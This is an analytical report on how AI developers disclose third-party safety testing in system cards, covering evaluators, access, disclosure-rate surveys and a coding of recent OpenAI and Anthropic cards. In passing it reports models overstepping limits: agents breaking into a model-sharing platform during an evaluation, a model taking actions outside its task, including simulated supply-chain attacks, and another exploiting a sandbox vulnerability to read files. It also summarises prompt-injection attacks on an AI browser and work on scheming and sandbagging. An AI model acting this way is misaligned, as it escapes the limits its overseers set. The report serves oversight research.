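# Third-Party AI Safety Testing Claims That Leave Out Who Tested and How

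## What does it mean to say that a third party tested a model?

In third-party safety testing, people outside the company that developed an AI model check it for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and for weaknesses in the safeguards meant to contain those abilities. Developers report this work in the documents they publish with a new model. Few outsiders can examine a model before its release, so most readers know of the testing only through what the developer writes, and developers differ widely in how much they write.

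xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, reports in its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) that it gave "third-party evaluators access to an early snapshot" of the model to test its refusal policy, the rules on which requests the model should turn down. The passage does not name the evaluators, give a date or report any findings. By contrast, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* under its own name. METR specifies that "GPT-5" means the version called gpt-5-thinking, and that it was testing whether the model could pose catastrophic risks through any of three particular threats. It also discloses that it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text.

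The GPT-5 and Grok accounts are both third-party testing claims, meaning public statements that outsiders tested a model or reviewed its safety. xAI's account of Grok is an unattributed claim because it doesn't identify the evaluators. Readers who doubt it can only ask xAI, whereas those with doubts about the GPT-5 account can ask METR.

### System cards

Most such claims appear in a system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its testing, risks and safeguards. Some developers call it a model card or model report. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research centre Simula, describes system cards as technical reports on how AI systems "are developed, evaluated and deployed". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) promises "essential information" on a model's known limitations, mitigations and safety performance.

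The developer writes the system card, decides what goes into it and can change it afterwards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on 3 September, and by the end of the month its change log had six entries. One of them corrected scores on a health benchmark that OpenAI had run with the wrong settings.

The cards are long, and the people who work through them are mostly specialists. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, an outside commentary on two Anthropic models, puts their card at more than 200 pages. Simula's researchers compared one Anthropic card with four earlier ones and with cards from OpenAI and Google to assess the quality of the reporting, not the models. Journalists and campaign groups also read the cards, often looking for what is missing.

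When a model or system card describes outside testing, the description is usually the developer's summary of someone else's work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company puts summaries in its system cards, and that outside assessors may publish fuller reports once OpenAI has reviewed and approved them.

### Who does the testing, and what counts as a test

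Governments run some of the best-known evaluators. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested frontier systems since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Other evaluators are independent research organisations, such as METR, which TIME describes as an AI-safety nonprofit, and Apollo Research. Apollo is known for studying whether models scheme, that is, pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. Some evaluators are commercial firms, such as Gray Swan, which builds automated tools for attacking AI systems and which OpenAI names as a partner in testing GPT-6 Astra. Developers also hire individual experts. For GPT-5, OpenAI asked a panel of specialists to try biological scenarios they had devised on a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful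 requests. The panel then scored how much help the model would give to an expert and to a novice.

Third parties run several kinds of test. In a benchmark run, testers give the model a fixed set of problems and score its answers. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which was used in the outside assessment of GPT-5, is a benchmark. In red-teaming, people or programs try to get the model to produce what it should withhold. A human uplift study compares what people can do with and without the model's help. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) draws on a randomised trial of this kind, in which Panoplia Laboratories compared how novices with AI models and novices with only the internet performed on physical laboratory work relevant to a biological threat.

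Other evaluators review a developer's tests without running any themselves. When OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, it wanted to know how dangerous they might become if a malicious user trained them further. OpenAI ran those experiments itself, saying that few outsiders had the infrastructure, and invited outside assessors to review its methods and results. The review took several weeks and led to changes in the procedure, but the assessors did not test the models themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest developers, acknowledges that a review of methodology cannot catch errors that emerge only when someone runs the test.

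The Forum sorts outside assessments by purpose. Some confirm the developer's own evaluation by repeating it or checking its reasoning. Others test the same safety claim by methods the assessor chooses. A third kind, which the Forum calls "supplementation", provides the developer with expertise or extra labour, for example to design a test in a specialised field. The Forum says supplementation has less to do with evaluating safety claims. A developer could truthfully write "we worked with external experts" about any of these assessments, though a contractor who helped to build the developer's test has not checked the developer's conclusion.

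The range of what counts as third-party testing widened again in 2026, as some evaluators moved inside the companies. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, reported that METR researchers would be able to use Anthropic's internal systems much as its staff do. The argument for such arrangements is that outside testing had come too late. Apollo Research writes in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outsiders often saw only the final checkpoint (a version of a model saved at a particular point in training), shortly before release. Apollo argues that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into that model-sharing platform during an evaluation, because the trouble arose much earlier in development.

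### Seven facts a claim can state or omit

With so much variety behind one phrase, a reader needs particulars. Seven of them, the disclosure items, cover most of what matters.

| Disclosure item | What it tells the reader | What the reader loses without it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Who did the testing | Any way to judge the tester's competence and ties to the developer, or to ask the tester whether the account is right |
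| Object tested | Which model and checkpoint, with which safeguards switched on | Assurance that the findings apply to the model people can actually use |
| Access | What the tester could see and change | The means to tell a safe model from a tester with a restricted view |
| Time | When the testing took place and how long it lasted | The difference between a brief look and a long study, and whether results arrived before the release decision |
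| Method | The tasks, the scoring and the elicitation (the prompts, tools, budget and training used to draw out the model's full ability) | A basis for repeating the test or judging what it could have detected |
| Result | What the tester found, including anything unfavourable | Everything except the fact that some testing occurred |
| Control of publication | Who could edit, approve or block the tester's account | The means to tell a tester who found no problem from one who was not free to report it |

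A tester with black-box access can query the model and read its outputs. With grey-box access, the tester can see some of the model's internals. With white-box access, the tester has full use of the internals, including the weights, which are the numerical values that training produces.

The labels "black-box" and "grey-box" don't fully describe a tester's access. OpenAI let several of GPT-5's assessors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it generates before it answers, which helped them look for cases where the model was underperforming on purpose. That access could arguably be called either black-box or grey-box. The term "black-box" also doesn't indicate whether the safety filters were on, which can change what a tester sees.

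A developer can withhold one detail about a test and still disclose much of the rest. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), compiled by a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, records that Google did not name the outside organisations that tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also lists the version tested (Preview 05-06) and the deepest access any tester had, which was black-box access with the safety filters disabled. The longest continuous access for any one tester lasted between three and five weeks, and testers could send more queries than the public, up to a cap. This account is far more detailed than the Grok passage, which identifies what the evaluators examined only as "an early snapshot". Naming the evaluators would not make up for the details missing from that passage.

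### What the claim asserts

Testing claims also differ in how much they assert. A developer may say that testing happened, that it found something, or that the finding supports releasing the model. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the next.

xAI's sentence stays at the lowest level. Read strictly, it reports only that evaluators received access for the purpose of testing. Google went much further with Gemini 3 Pro. It reported that the "third party evaluator(s)" for chemical and biological risks found some time saved for technically trained users and little benefit, sometimes a negative one, for others. On radiological and nuclear risks the outside rating was "moderate" potential for misuse, on a scale running from minimal to catastrophic. Google added that the outside findings informed its judgement that the model had not reached its danger thresholds, and that they confirmed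 the effectiveness of its approach to assessing and mitigating risk.

Google makes all three assertions, and the brackets in "evaluator(s)" leave it unclear whether each finding came from one organisation or several. The outside evaluators also tested what Google calls a "similar earlier version" of the model, not the final version. Readers have only Google's word that the final version was not materially more capable, because the evidence came from Google's own evaluations.

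Naming the tester does not show what the testing established. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it reported that it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards and that its own external red-teaming had confirmed the fix. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), UK AISI had evaluated the model but could not properly run the tests needed to verify the final configuration. The statement "UK AISI tested GPT-5.5" was true but did not establish that the safeguards worked at launch.

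Outside findings can also be unwelcome. Futurum's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, an industry analysis, reports that UK AISI saw the model take actions outside its assigned task in a minority of cases, including simulated supply-chain attacks, even when the limits of the task were explicit. OpenAI released the model and disclosed the finding. The disclosure is more useful to readers than a bare statement that testing took place, but it isn't an endorsement.

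The phrase "consistent with" calls for particular care. Anthropic judged the risk from Claude Fable 5.1 in automated AI research to be low, and wrote that METR's testing "produced findings consistent with this assessment". This claim names the tester and covers only one area of risk. But a finding can be consistent with both low and somewhat higher risk, and only the details of the test would show which levels of risk it ruled out.

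### "Not disclosed" and "not done"

When a system card does not mention outside testing, there may have been none, or the developer may have left it out. It can be hard to tell which, as with Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025. Fortune (2025) reported in April that the model was available without a model card. Google told the magazine that the model had undergone "pre-release testing", including internal evaluations, but did not answer its questions about whether UK AISI had been involved. According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, the card that Google published on 16 April did not mention external testing, and Google revised it on 28 April to mention "third party external testers" without identifying them.

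Someone reading the card on 20 April might have concluded that no outsider had tested the model. By May, they would have learned from the card that outsiders had tested it, but not whether they did so before the public got access. The later record from the Future of Life Institute doesn't answer that question, because "05-06" in the version name is a date in May, after both cards.

Occasionally there is better evidence that a test did not take place. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that UK AISI, which had tested Claude Mythos 5, did not get its successor, Mythos 5.1, before release. But this report covers only one evaluator. METR had tested Fable 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1 with extra filters.

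### The complaint in 2024

Complaints about unspecified testers go back at least to 2024, when the blog AI Lab Watch compared what the leading developers disclosed about outside evaluation before release. It found that Google DeepMind had shared Gemini 1.0 Ultra with external groups it did not specify, apparently including UK AISI. Those groups had to test the model with its safety training and filters in place and could not train it further, and the company had published none of their results. METR had evaluated GPT-4 and Claude 2 in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since, though it was widely thought to have standing access to unreleased models. The post also objected to treating red-teaming as equivalent to evaluation. By its account, red-teaming involved about ten hours' work by each of several experts, while evaluation used test suites that had taken specialists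 some 10,000 hours to develop.

The post then needed a correction because it had missed a passage deep in Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The passage described paid outside groups, again unnamed, that had several weeks of black-box access to a February 2024 checkpoint and could turn the filters off. Anyone who counts omissions risks the same mistake, since a fact missing from one document may appear in another.

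Google drew the same objection after a later Gemini release. The blog thezvi credited the company with publishing its safety results on time, but added, "I do not understand why external testing institutions are not named." By September 2026 evaluators were also asking for openness about testing. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators working inside AI companies to be open about their methods and findings, the nature of their access and the terms of the evaluation, and for the companies to help them do this.

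## How often do published reports leave these facts out?

By June 2026, only four of nine leading AI developers had outside safety testers whose names were on record for their main model. The four were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and the other five were xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral. The count comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment in which the Institute's staff gather evidence and seven experts grade each company.

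The staff used system cards, research papers and news reports available up to 3 June, and a 35-question survey that they emailed to the companies in April. In the survey, they asked each company whether it had commissioned independent organisations to test its most capable public model before release and, if so, which ones. Five of the nine companies replied.

Z.ai replied that it had commissioned no outside testing before release. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral did not reply, and the Institute found no public mention of such testing for any of them. xAI did not reply either, and the Institute's entry for its Grok 4.1 model reads "Not specified in the system card". So for four of the five developers without named testers, readers can't tell whether any outside testing took place.

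Google DeepMind counts among the developers with named testers only because it answered the Institute's survey. It said the outside experts who had worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. In its summaries of Google's published documents, the Institute calls them only "third-party evaluators", so the model card and safety report apparently don't name them.

The Institute warns that it cannot verify what companies tell it and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Its count therefore shows how many developers named a tester, whether or not the tests took place as described.

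The lists of names also need careful reading, because a named organisation may not have tested the model independently. In its reply, OpenAI named METR as one of the independent laboratories it works with, but said METR had chosen not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked capacity and partly because the two were already working on a longer project together. Meta listed eight organisations for its Muse Spark model. Four of them (Deloitte, Faculty AI, SecureBio and Frontier Design) worked on biological risks, and Meta says their work ranged from modelling threats and designing experiments to interpreting the results. Some of that sounds closer to what the Frontier Model Forum calls supplementation, in which outsiders help with the developer's own test, than to an independent check.

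### The rate depends on which developers are in the count

The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), allows a year-on-year comparison because it covered eight of the same nine companies and also asked them six questions about external testing. In November 2025, the Institute recorded named testers for Anthropic, OpenAI and Z.ai. Google DeepMind and xAI said that outsiders had tested their models but did not name the testers. The Institute found no mention of outside testing for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

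Two of the eight developers (25%) had therefore claimed outside testing without naming the testers. Three of the eight had made no such claim, so the rate among the five that had was 40%. The 25% figure describes the industry as a whole, while the 40% figure is more relevant to a reader who has seen a testing claim and wants to know how often such claims leave out the testers' names.

The survey also affects the rate. For xAI and Z.ai, the Institute cites only their survey replies, so neither claim comes from a document the developer published with its model. The table shows how excluding those private replies affects the 2025 and 2026 counts.

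| Evidence counted | Developers with unnamed testers | Share of all developers | Share of developers claiming outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, documents and survey | Google DeepMind, xAI | 2 of 8 (25%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |
| November 2025, documents only | Google DeepMind | 1 of 8 (13%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| June 2026, documents and survey | None | 0 of 9 | 0 of 4 |
| June 2026, documents only | Google DeepMind | 1 of 9 (11%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |

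On the fullest evidence, the omission rate among developers claiming outside testing fell from 40% to zero in about seven months. Two companies account for the entire drop. Google DeepMind gave the Institute names that it had withheld the year before. xAI stopped answering the survey, so its unattributed claim disappeared and the Institute had nothing to replace it with. The rate can therefore fall either because a developer discloses more or because it discloses nothing.

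The rate also depends on which model is counted. For xAI, the Institute's entry on outside testing concerns Grok 4.1. The card for the later Grok 4.20 does claim outside testing, without naming the testers. If that card replaced the Grok 4.1 card, five developers would have claimed testing in their own documents and two of them, again 40%, would have left out the names.

Z.ai's record is harder to interpret. In 2025 it told the Institute that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a body under the country's industry ministry, had evaluated its GLM-4.6 model for "general safety issues". In 2026 it said it had commissioned no outside testing. The Institute lists the 2026 answer under a newer model, GLM 5, but the model list printed with the survey questions still shows GLM-4.6 for Z.ai. The company may have stopped using outside testers or may have understood the question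 differently the second time.

The count covers five developers, so a change by one of them shifts the result by 20 percentage points. Five developers are too few to establish a trend, but the figures can show that unattributed claims occur among the largest companies and which companies make them.

### Developers can name the tester and omit the rest

The four developers with named testers in 2026 still left out other details. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported that the longest continuous access for any one evaluator was between two and three weeks. The Future of Life Institute has no such figure for Anthropic or Meta. OpenAI disclosed that its outside tests finished after the model was in broad internal use, and Meta disclosed that its tests finished before. Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not specify the order. Anthropic and OpenAI reported that evaluators could publish their findings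 after company review, while Google DeepMind and Meta did not specify whether their evaluators could publish.

A developer can also describe how testing was done without naming the testers. In 2025 xAI told the Institute that testers had used a helpful-only model, that at least one had continuous access for more than five weeks, and that the company released the same version it had used in its final round of safety evaluations. This was the longest access any developer reported that year, but because xAI named no evaluators, outsiders could not ask one about it.

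These cases are a reason not to treat naming testers as a measure of openness in general. The panel's grades aren't conclusive either, because each expert weighed the indicators as they saw fit. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all received a C+ for risk assessment even though their disclosures about outside testing differ in several respects.

The Institute also looked for cases where a company commissioned outsiders to check the accuracy and conduct of its own dangerous-capability tests. It found no mention of this for any of the nine flagship models. OpenAI's gpt-oss experiments did receive such a review, but the Institute assessed a different OpenAI model.

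### What evaluation reports say about access and conflicts of interest

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed scores for the other disclosure items. It rates 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, all on advanced models, for nine kinds of information. Each report received two points for covering a topic comprehensively, one for covering it minimally and none for leaving it out. The scores measure only how much a report disclosed, so a report stating that nobody had reviewed the work, and justifying this, would have earned full marks for its account of review.

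Five of the nine topics match or nearly match disclosure items. The table gives the published averages, along with counts taken from the scores of the individual reports.

| Topic | Average score, out of 2 | Reports with any information | Reports with full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 | 12 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| What they evaluated | 1.25 | 20 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| How they evaluated it | 1.15 | 20 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
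| Access and resources | 0.35 | 7 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Integrity of the process | 0.15 | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Every report gave some information about what the evaluators tested and how. Only seven gave any about the evaluators' access to the model or their computing resources and time, and none did so comprehensively. Three touched on "integrity", which covers how the developer or evaluator chose the people involved, what they were paid and whether they had conflicts of interest. Staufer and colleagues point out that even in those three, the details tended to concern people hired to provide a human score for comparison rather than the evaluators themselves.

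The score for "who" measures whether a report describes the evaluators' expertise and background, not whether it names them. Twelve reports described the evaluators' expertise and three described their background. Apollo Research, UK AISI and METR each published a report that scored zero on this topic, although all three organisations put their names to their work, so readers know whom to ask and lack only the evaluators' qualifications. A developer could earn a point by describing its testers as experienced virologists without identifying any of them.

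Thirteen of the 20 reports came from developers, including system cards and technical papers, and seven came from outside evaluators. The developers' reports averaged 0.85 on "who", compared with 0.57 for the evaluators' reports. None of the evaluators' reports included anything that counted towards integrity, but they scored slightly higher on access, at 0.43 against 0.31. The groups are too small to support firm conclusions about these differences, but the scores do show that outside evaluators, as well as developers, leave these facts out of their own reports.

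One of the ten specialists the researchers interviewed suggested that reports omit these facts because writers are short of time and some believe the technical details are enough to show an evaluation's quality. An evaluator who believes this may leave out how the developer selected them without having anything to hide.

Reports from a single developer can also differ widely. Google DeepMind released two of the documents in the sample in December 2024. The card for its Gemma 2 model averaged 0.56 across the nine topics, and the technical paper on Gemini 1.5 averaged 1.44, the highest score of the 20. The Gemini paper also contains the passage on outside testing that AI Lab Watch missed and later had to issue a correction for. If only one of the two documents had been sampled, Google could have looked like either one of the least open developers or the most open, depending on which it was.

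The 20 reports are not a random sample, which limits how far the results apply beyond them. The researchers picked them for their focus on advanced systems and made sure to include both developers and outside organisations. Even in a random sample, a result of seven out of 20 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 59%. The researchers also caution that a three-point scale loses detail and that their survey is not exhaustive. The newest report dates from February 2025, before GPT-5 and every later model. *Audit Cards* is good evidence that reports of that period covered method far better than access or conflicts of interest, but it can't show how often reports cover any of the three now.

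### Many developers do not mention outside testing at all

Much less information is available about third-party testing of AI agents, which are products that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues documented 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. They found no information about third-party testing for 23 of the 30 (77%), and found documented testing for three: Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex.

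Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public sources such as product documentation, websites and published papers. They did no testing of their own. At least one other team member reviewed every entry, and the developers had four weeks to correct mistakes, though only four sent substantive comments. The researchers wrote "None found" where they could find no public information and "None" only where they could confirm that something did not exist.

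The figure of 23 therefore counts agents with no public information about outside testing. It includes developers that never commissioned an outside test and developers that commissioned one but never mentioned it. It should not include a developer that wrote only "external experts tested our agent", because even that vague sentence is public information. Any such claims in the sample would have to be among the other seven agents. The researchers describe three of those as documented, which leaves at most four agents with unattributed claims.

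HubSpot's Breeze is a tool that businesses use to build their own agents. HubSpot discloses that a firm called PacketLabs carried out penetration testing, an authorised attempt to break into the system, but gives no method or results. The claim would count as attributed in a survey of whether evaluators are named, but a customer can't learn from it what PacketLabs tried or whether it succeeded.

The index also leaves out testing that may be relevant. It records only tests of the agent itself, and most agents run on a model that another company developed. Breeze, for example, runs solely on OpenAI's models. UK AISI and others have tested several of these, but their tests don't count towards Breeze's entry. The rule has a good reason, since a model can behave differently once a product gives it tools, memory and permission to act. Still, an agent listed as having "no third-party testing information"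 may run on a model that outsiders have tested.

Outsiders may also test a product without the developer's involvement. The researchers found no third-party testing disclosed for Comet, a browser from Perplexity that can act on the user's behalf. But security researchers had examined Comet in 2025 and found several ways to hijack it, such as hiding instructions in a web page for it to carry out. They published their findings, but a survey of developers' disclosures would miss them.

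Other safety information is often missing too. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, the summary on the index's website, reports that 25 of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests. Developers disclosed a safety evaluation of the agent as a whole for only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy. Across all the safety fields, the researchers found no information for 135 of 240 entries (56%), so information on third-party testing was missing more often than safety information in general.

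A developer criticized for claiming outside testing without naming the tester can add the name or delete the claim. Either would lower the rate of unattributed claims. Only a survey that also counts cases where developers say nothing about outside testing, as the agent researchers did, would show people trying to improve disclosure which had happened.

### Specialists call vague claims frequent but have not counted them

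*Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal by field insiders for independent audits of AI companies, reports that system cards frequently "only mention third-party evaluators in the abstract" and give little detail on method (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). It adds that some cards do name the evaluators, and that the evaluators or the companies sometimes publish fuller accounts elsewhere. It describes public reporting as sparse and inconsistent, both between developers and between reports by the same developer.

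They single out Google DeepMind for often mentioning third-party assessment without naming the people or organisations involved. They say outsiders then usually can't tell whether the assessors are allowed to discuss their work, or how rigorous it was compared with better-documented tests. In a later survey reply to the Future of Life Institute, the company addressed part of this complaint for one model, but did not say whether Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis may speak about what they found.

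Brundage and colleagues attribute some of the opacity to contracts, which developers and evaluators usually negotiate privately and case by case, and which often limit what an evaluator can disclose. They accept that some details should stay out of public documents because they could help someone cause harm, but they think this explains at most part of what is missing. That seems right for most of the seven disclosure items. Publishing the exact tasks in a biological weapons test may be dangerous, but it is hard to see how disclosing the length of the test or the tester's right to publish could be.

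This evidence is limited because it does not quantify "frequently". The appendix includes no sample of system cards and no rule for deciding when a mention is abstract. The writers relied on their own experience where they could not find published sources. Several of them work for METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators, so they know about arrangements that never become public, but they also have an interest in more demand for outside audits.

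Even this group's members were not aware of any third-party testing of Chinese systems before release, although Z.ai had by then told the Future of Life Institute about its work with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Z.ai had also said that outside evaluations of some risks came before broad use of the model inside the company. It disclosed this in reply to a survey, and the reply was printed in one cell of a large table. The disclosure evidently did not reach some of the people most likely to look for it.

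A limited search turned up no 2026 survey that counts unnamed evaluators directly. The closest is the Future of Life Institute's comparison, which treats each developer as a single unit and so hides differences within a single release. It counts OpenAI as a developer that names its testers. In its survey reply on GPT-5.5, OpenAI credits five organisations with testing the model's capabilities, including Irregular for cyberattacks and SecureBio for biology. It then says that "external redteamers" tested the model's cyber safeguards, without naming them there. Later in the reply, it says that Gray Swan and FAR.AI tried to break through the safeguards on key risks, so they may be those redteamers, or there may have been others.

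To count omissions directly, researchers would have to treat each of these statements as a separate claim and record which of the seven disclosure items it supplies. They would need to search the developer's other documents and the evaluator's publications before marking an item as missing. They would also have to decide in advance whether a name given only to a survey counts as disclosed, because that decision alone determines the result for Google DeepMind in 2026.

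## What do the latest system cards say, developer by developer?

The opening parts of OpenAI's and Anthropic's September 2026 system cards contain five claims that outsiders tested the models for safety. Two name the evaluator. None describes the evaluator's access, the date or length of the work, or the terms on which the evaluator could publish.

These figures come from a small count of the wording in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September. The count covers the executive summary and introduction of Anthropic's card and the first seven sections of OpenAI's, from the safety overview to hallucinations. Both cards say more about outside testing in later sections, which the count leaves out.

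### The documents and the coding rule

Both developers have published newer cards since. Anthropic released the card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November with its launch page, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI released its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. OpenAI's documents are especially hard to keep up with, and anyone looking for outside testing of "GPT-6" has four to search. In late September, the company added appendices to the Astra card on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and a line of always-on agents called dots. It then published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October.

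All five claims in the totals come from the September cards, which are one version behind the newest. For comparison, the table also includes METR's account of its work on Mythos 5.2, from Anthropic's November card. The totals exclude this account because it was included after METR chose to republish it, not found by searching the card.

The count does not cover Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Moonshot, Alibaba or DeepSeek, so it doesn't show whether they disclose more or less than OpenAI and Anthropic. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an index of system cards, lists recent ones for five of the six: Gemini 3.8 Flash and Muse Spark 1.3 (both September 2026), Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (both August), and Kimi K3 (July). It lists none for Alibaba. The index also lacks the November cards from OpenAI and Anthropic, so it may lack newer ones from the other developers too.

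A passage counts as a claim if the developer says that people outside the company tested the model or reviewed its safety. Headings don't count, and a benchmark that outsiders built counts only if the developer also reports that an outsider ran it. The count excludes the crowd workers Anthropic hires through data platforms, because Anthropic describes their work as helping to improve its models. It also excludes remarks about quality, such as the line on Anthropic's November launch page that "testers" found the new models clearer communicators.

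Each claim gets one of three marks for each disclosure item:

- **Stated** means that the passage contains a specific fact, such as an organisation's name, a snapshot or safeguard setting, a date or duration, a named task or a particular finding.
- **Partly** means that it contains only a general description, such as the model's name without a snapshot, or "jailbreak testing" without any tasks. (A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals.)
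- **Absent** means that the passage contains neither. Words such as "partner" do not count as identifying an evaluator.

The rule is lenient because a developer can earn full marks for method by naming the tasks, without explaining the scoring or elicitation, and full marks for time by giving either a date or a duration.

| Claim | Evaluator | Object tested | Access | Time | Method | Result | Control of publication |
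|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1: "External testing by AI safety researchers at METR produced findings consistent with this assessment" | Stated | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly | Absent |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1: "a partner observed Mythos 5.1 exploiting a sandbox vulnerability to read files" | Absent | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent | Stated | Absent |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1: "we also engage external evaluators to test different iterations of the model" | Absent | Partly | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
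| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra: "our program of rigorous internal and external jailbreak testing and remediation" | Absent | Partly | Absent | Absent | Partly | Partly | Absent |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra: "We also ran robustness evaluations in collaboration with Gray Swan" | Stated | Stated | Absent | Absent | Stated | Stated | Absent |
| **Stated, out of the 5 claims above** | **2** | **1** | **0** | **0** | **1** | **2** | **0** |
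| For comparison, METR's text on Mythos 5.2: "based on API access and some information provided by Anthropic" | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated |

Scoring five claims on seven items each gives 35 marks, of which six are "stated" (17%), seven are "partly" (20%) and 22 are "absent" (63%). Every claim identifies the model, and four of the five give some indication of the result. Access, time and control of publication are absent from all five. The 2025 scores by Staufer and colleagues showed a similar imbalance, with evaluation reports covering the subject of a test far better than the evaluator's access.

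Gray Swan's work accounts for four of the six "stated" marks. Gray Swan tested indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while doing another task. OpenAI reports that the test used 1,810 curated attacks on a checkpoint with its safeguards on. The estimated attack success rate over 15 attempts per scenario was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, the model resisted 99.79% of attacks on average. The two results are not directly comparable because one covers 15 attempts and the other a single query, which readers can tell only because the card gives the number of attempts. The card also reports that the attacks came from contests held up to April 2026, but it doesn't give the date of the test.

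Two developers and five claims are too few to support an estimate for the industry. One coder assigned all the marks, and a second might disagree about some of them. For instance, a coder who counted "a partner" and "external evaluators" as partial descriptions of an evaluator would mark only OpenAI's jailbreak claim "absent" for that item. An "absent" mark applies only to the passage, not the whole system card. Anthropic notes in its introduction that later sections describe each tester's contribution.

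### A summary can change the meaning of an outside finding

METR describes its assessment in one of those later sections, on page 40 of the Mythos 5.1 card, and republished the text on its website (METR, 2026). Anthropic let METR send requests to the model through an API for ten business days and see the model's reasoning. METR's tasks for the model included Sunlight, which involves open-ended research and a written report, and a restricted version of NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model quickly. In a note above the republished text, METR adds that it wrote the first draft, that Anthropic could edit it and that METR approved the final wording.

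These details would fill all four gaps in the summary's claim about METR and reduce the total "absent" marks from 22 to 18. They are in the same card or on METR's website, so nobody concealed them. But a reader who stopped at the summary would learn only that METR did some testing and that its findings were "consistent" with Anthropic's.

The fuller text also describes a different kind of exercise. Anthropic's summary refers to "external testing", but METR writes that it based its assessment primarily on information from Anthropic and on what it already knew about earlier models. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR ran its own tests to complement that evidence.

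If the developer supplies most of the evidence, the evaluator's agreement is a weaker independent check than "external testing" suggests. An error in Anthropic's benchmark scores, for example, could have misled both Anthropic and METR in the same way. METR still made its own judgement, and it may have learned more from the 212 scores than it could have from ten days of its own testing.

Anthropic had used almost the same sentence in June, in the summary of its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It concluded that the model remained well below the company's engineers at AI research and that the model's abilities were improving at the expected rate, and it wrote that external testing by METR "was consistent with this conclusion". METR's work on that model had a different basis. METR (2026) put its own capability testing first among its sources and said that Anthropic had provided a small amount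 of additional information. The two summaries do not show that the basis changed between June and September.

The June sentence also omits that METR's tests did not establish an upper bound on what Mythos 5 could do. METR had chosen 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound, but it would have needed more hard tasks to establish one from testing alone. METR did judge that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It also described its results as "consistent with" progress roughly on trend, so Anthropic's wording is faithful to METR's conclusion.

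METR has also said what its agreement does not cover. Three weeks after the Mythos 5.1 card, METR (2026) published its account of another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, based on a further ten business days of API access. METR said it had gathered evidence about the model's research abilities but had not tried to verify that Anthropic was complying with any threshold in its policies. It also had not tried to establish whether the model had particular alignment properties (alignment is the extent to which a model behaves as its developer intends). A developer that puts a METR finding beside its own judgement about a threshold can easily give the impression that METR endorsed that judgement.

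### Which evaluators the developers name, and for which risks

OpenAI makes evaluators easier to find by naming them in its headings. The contents list of its Astra card has entries for UK AISI and Apollo Research on alignment, and another for UK AISI on monitorability, meaning how well people can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. The sections are short. Apollo's fits on page 43, and the UK AISI section before it starts on page 41.

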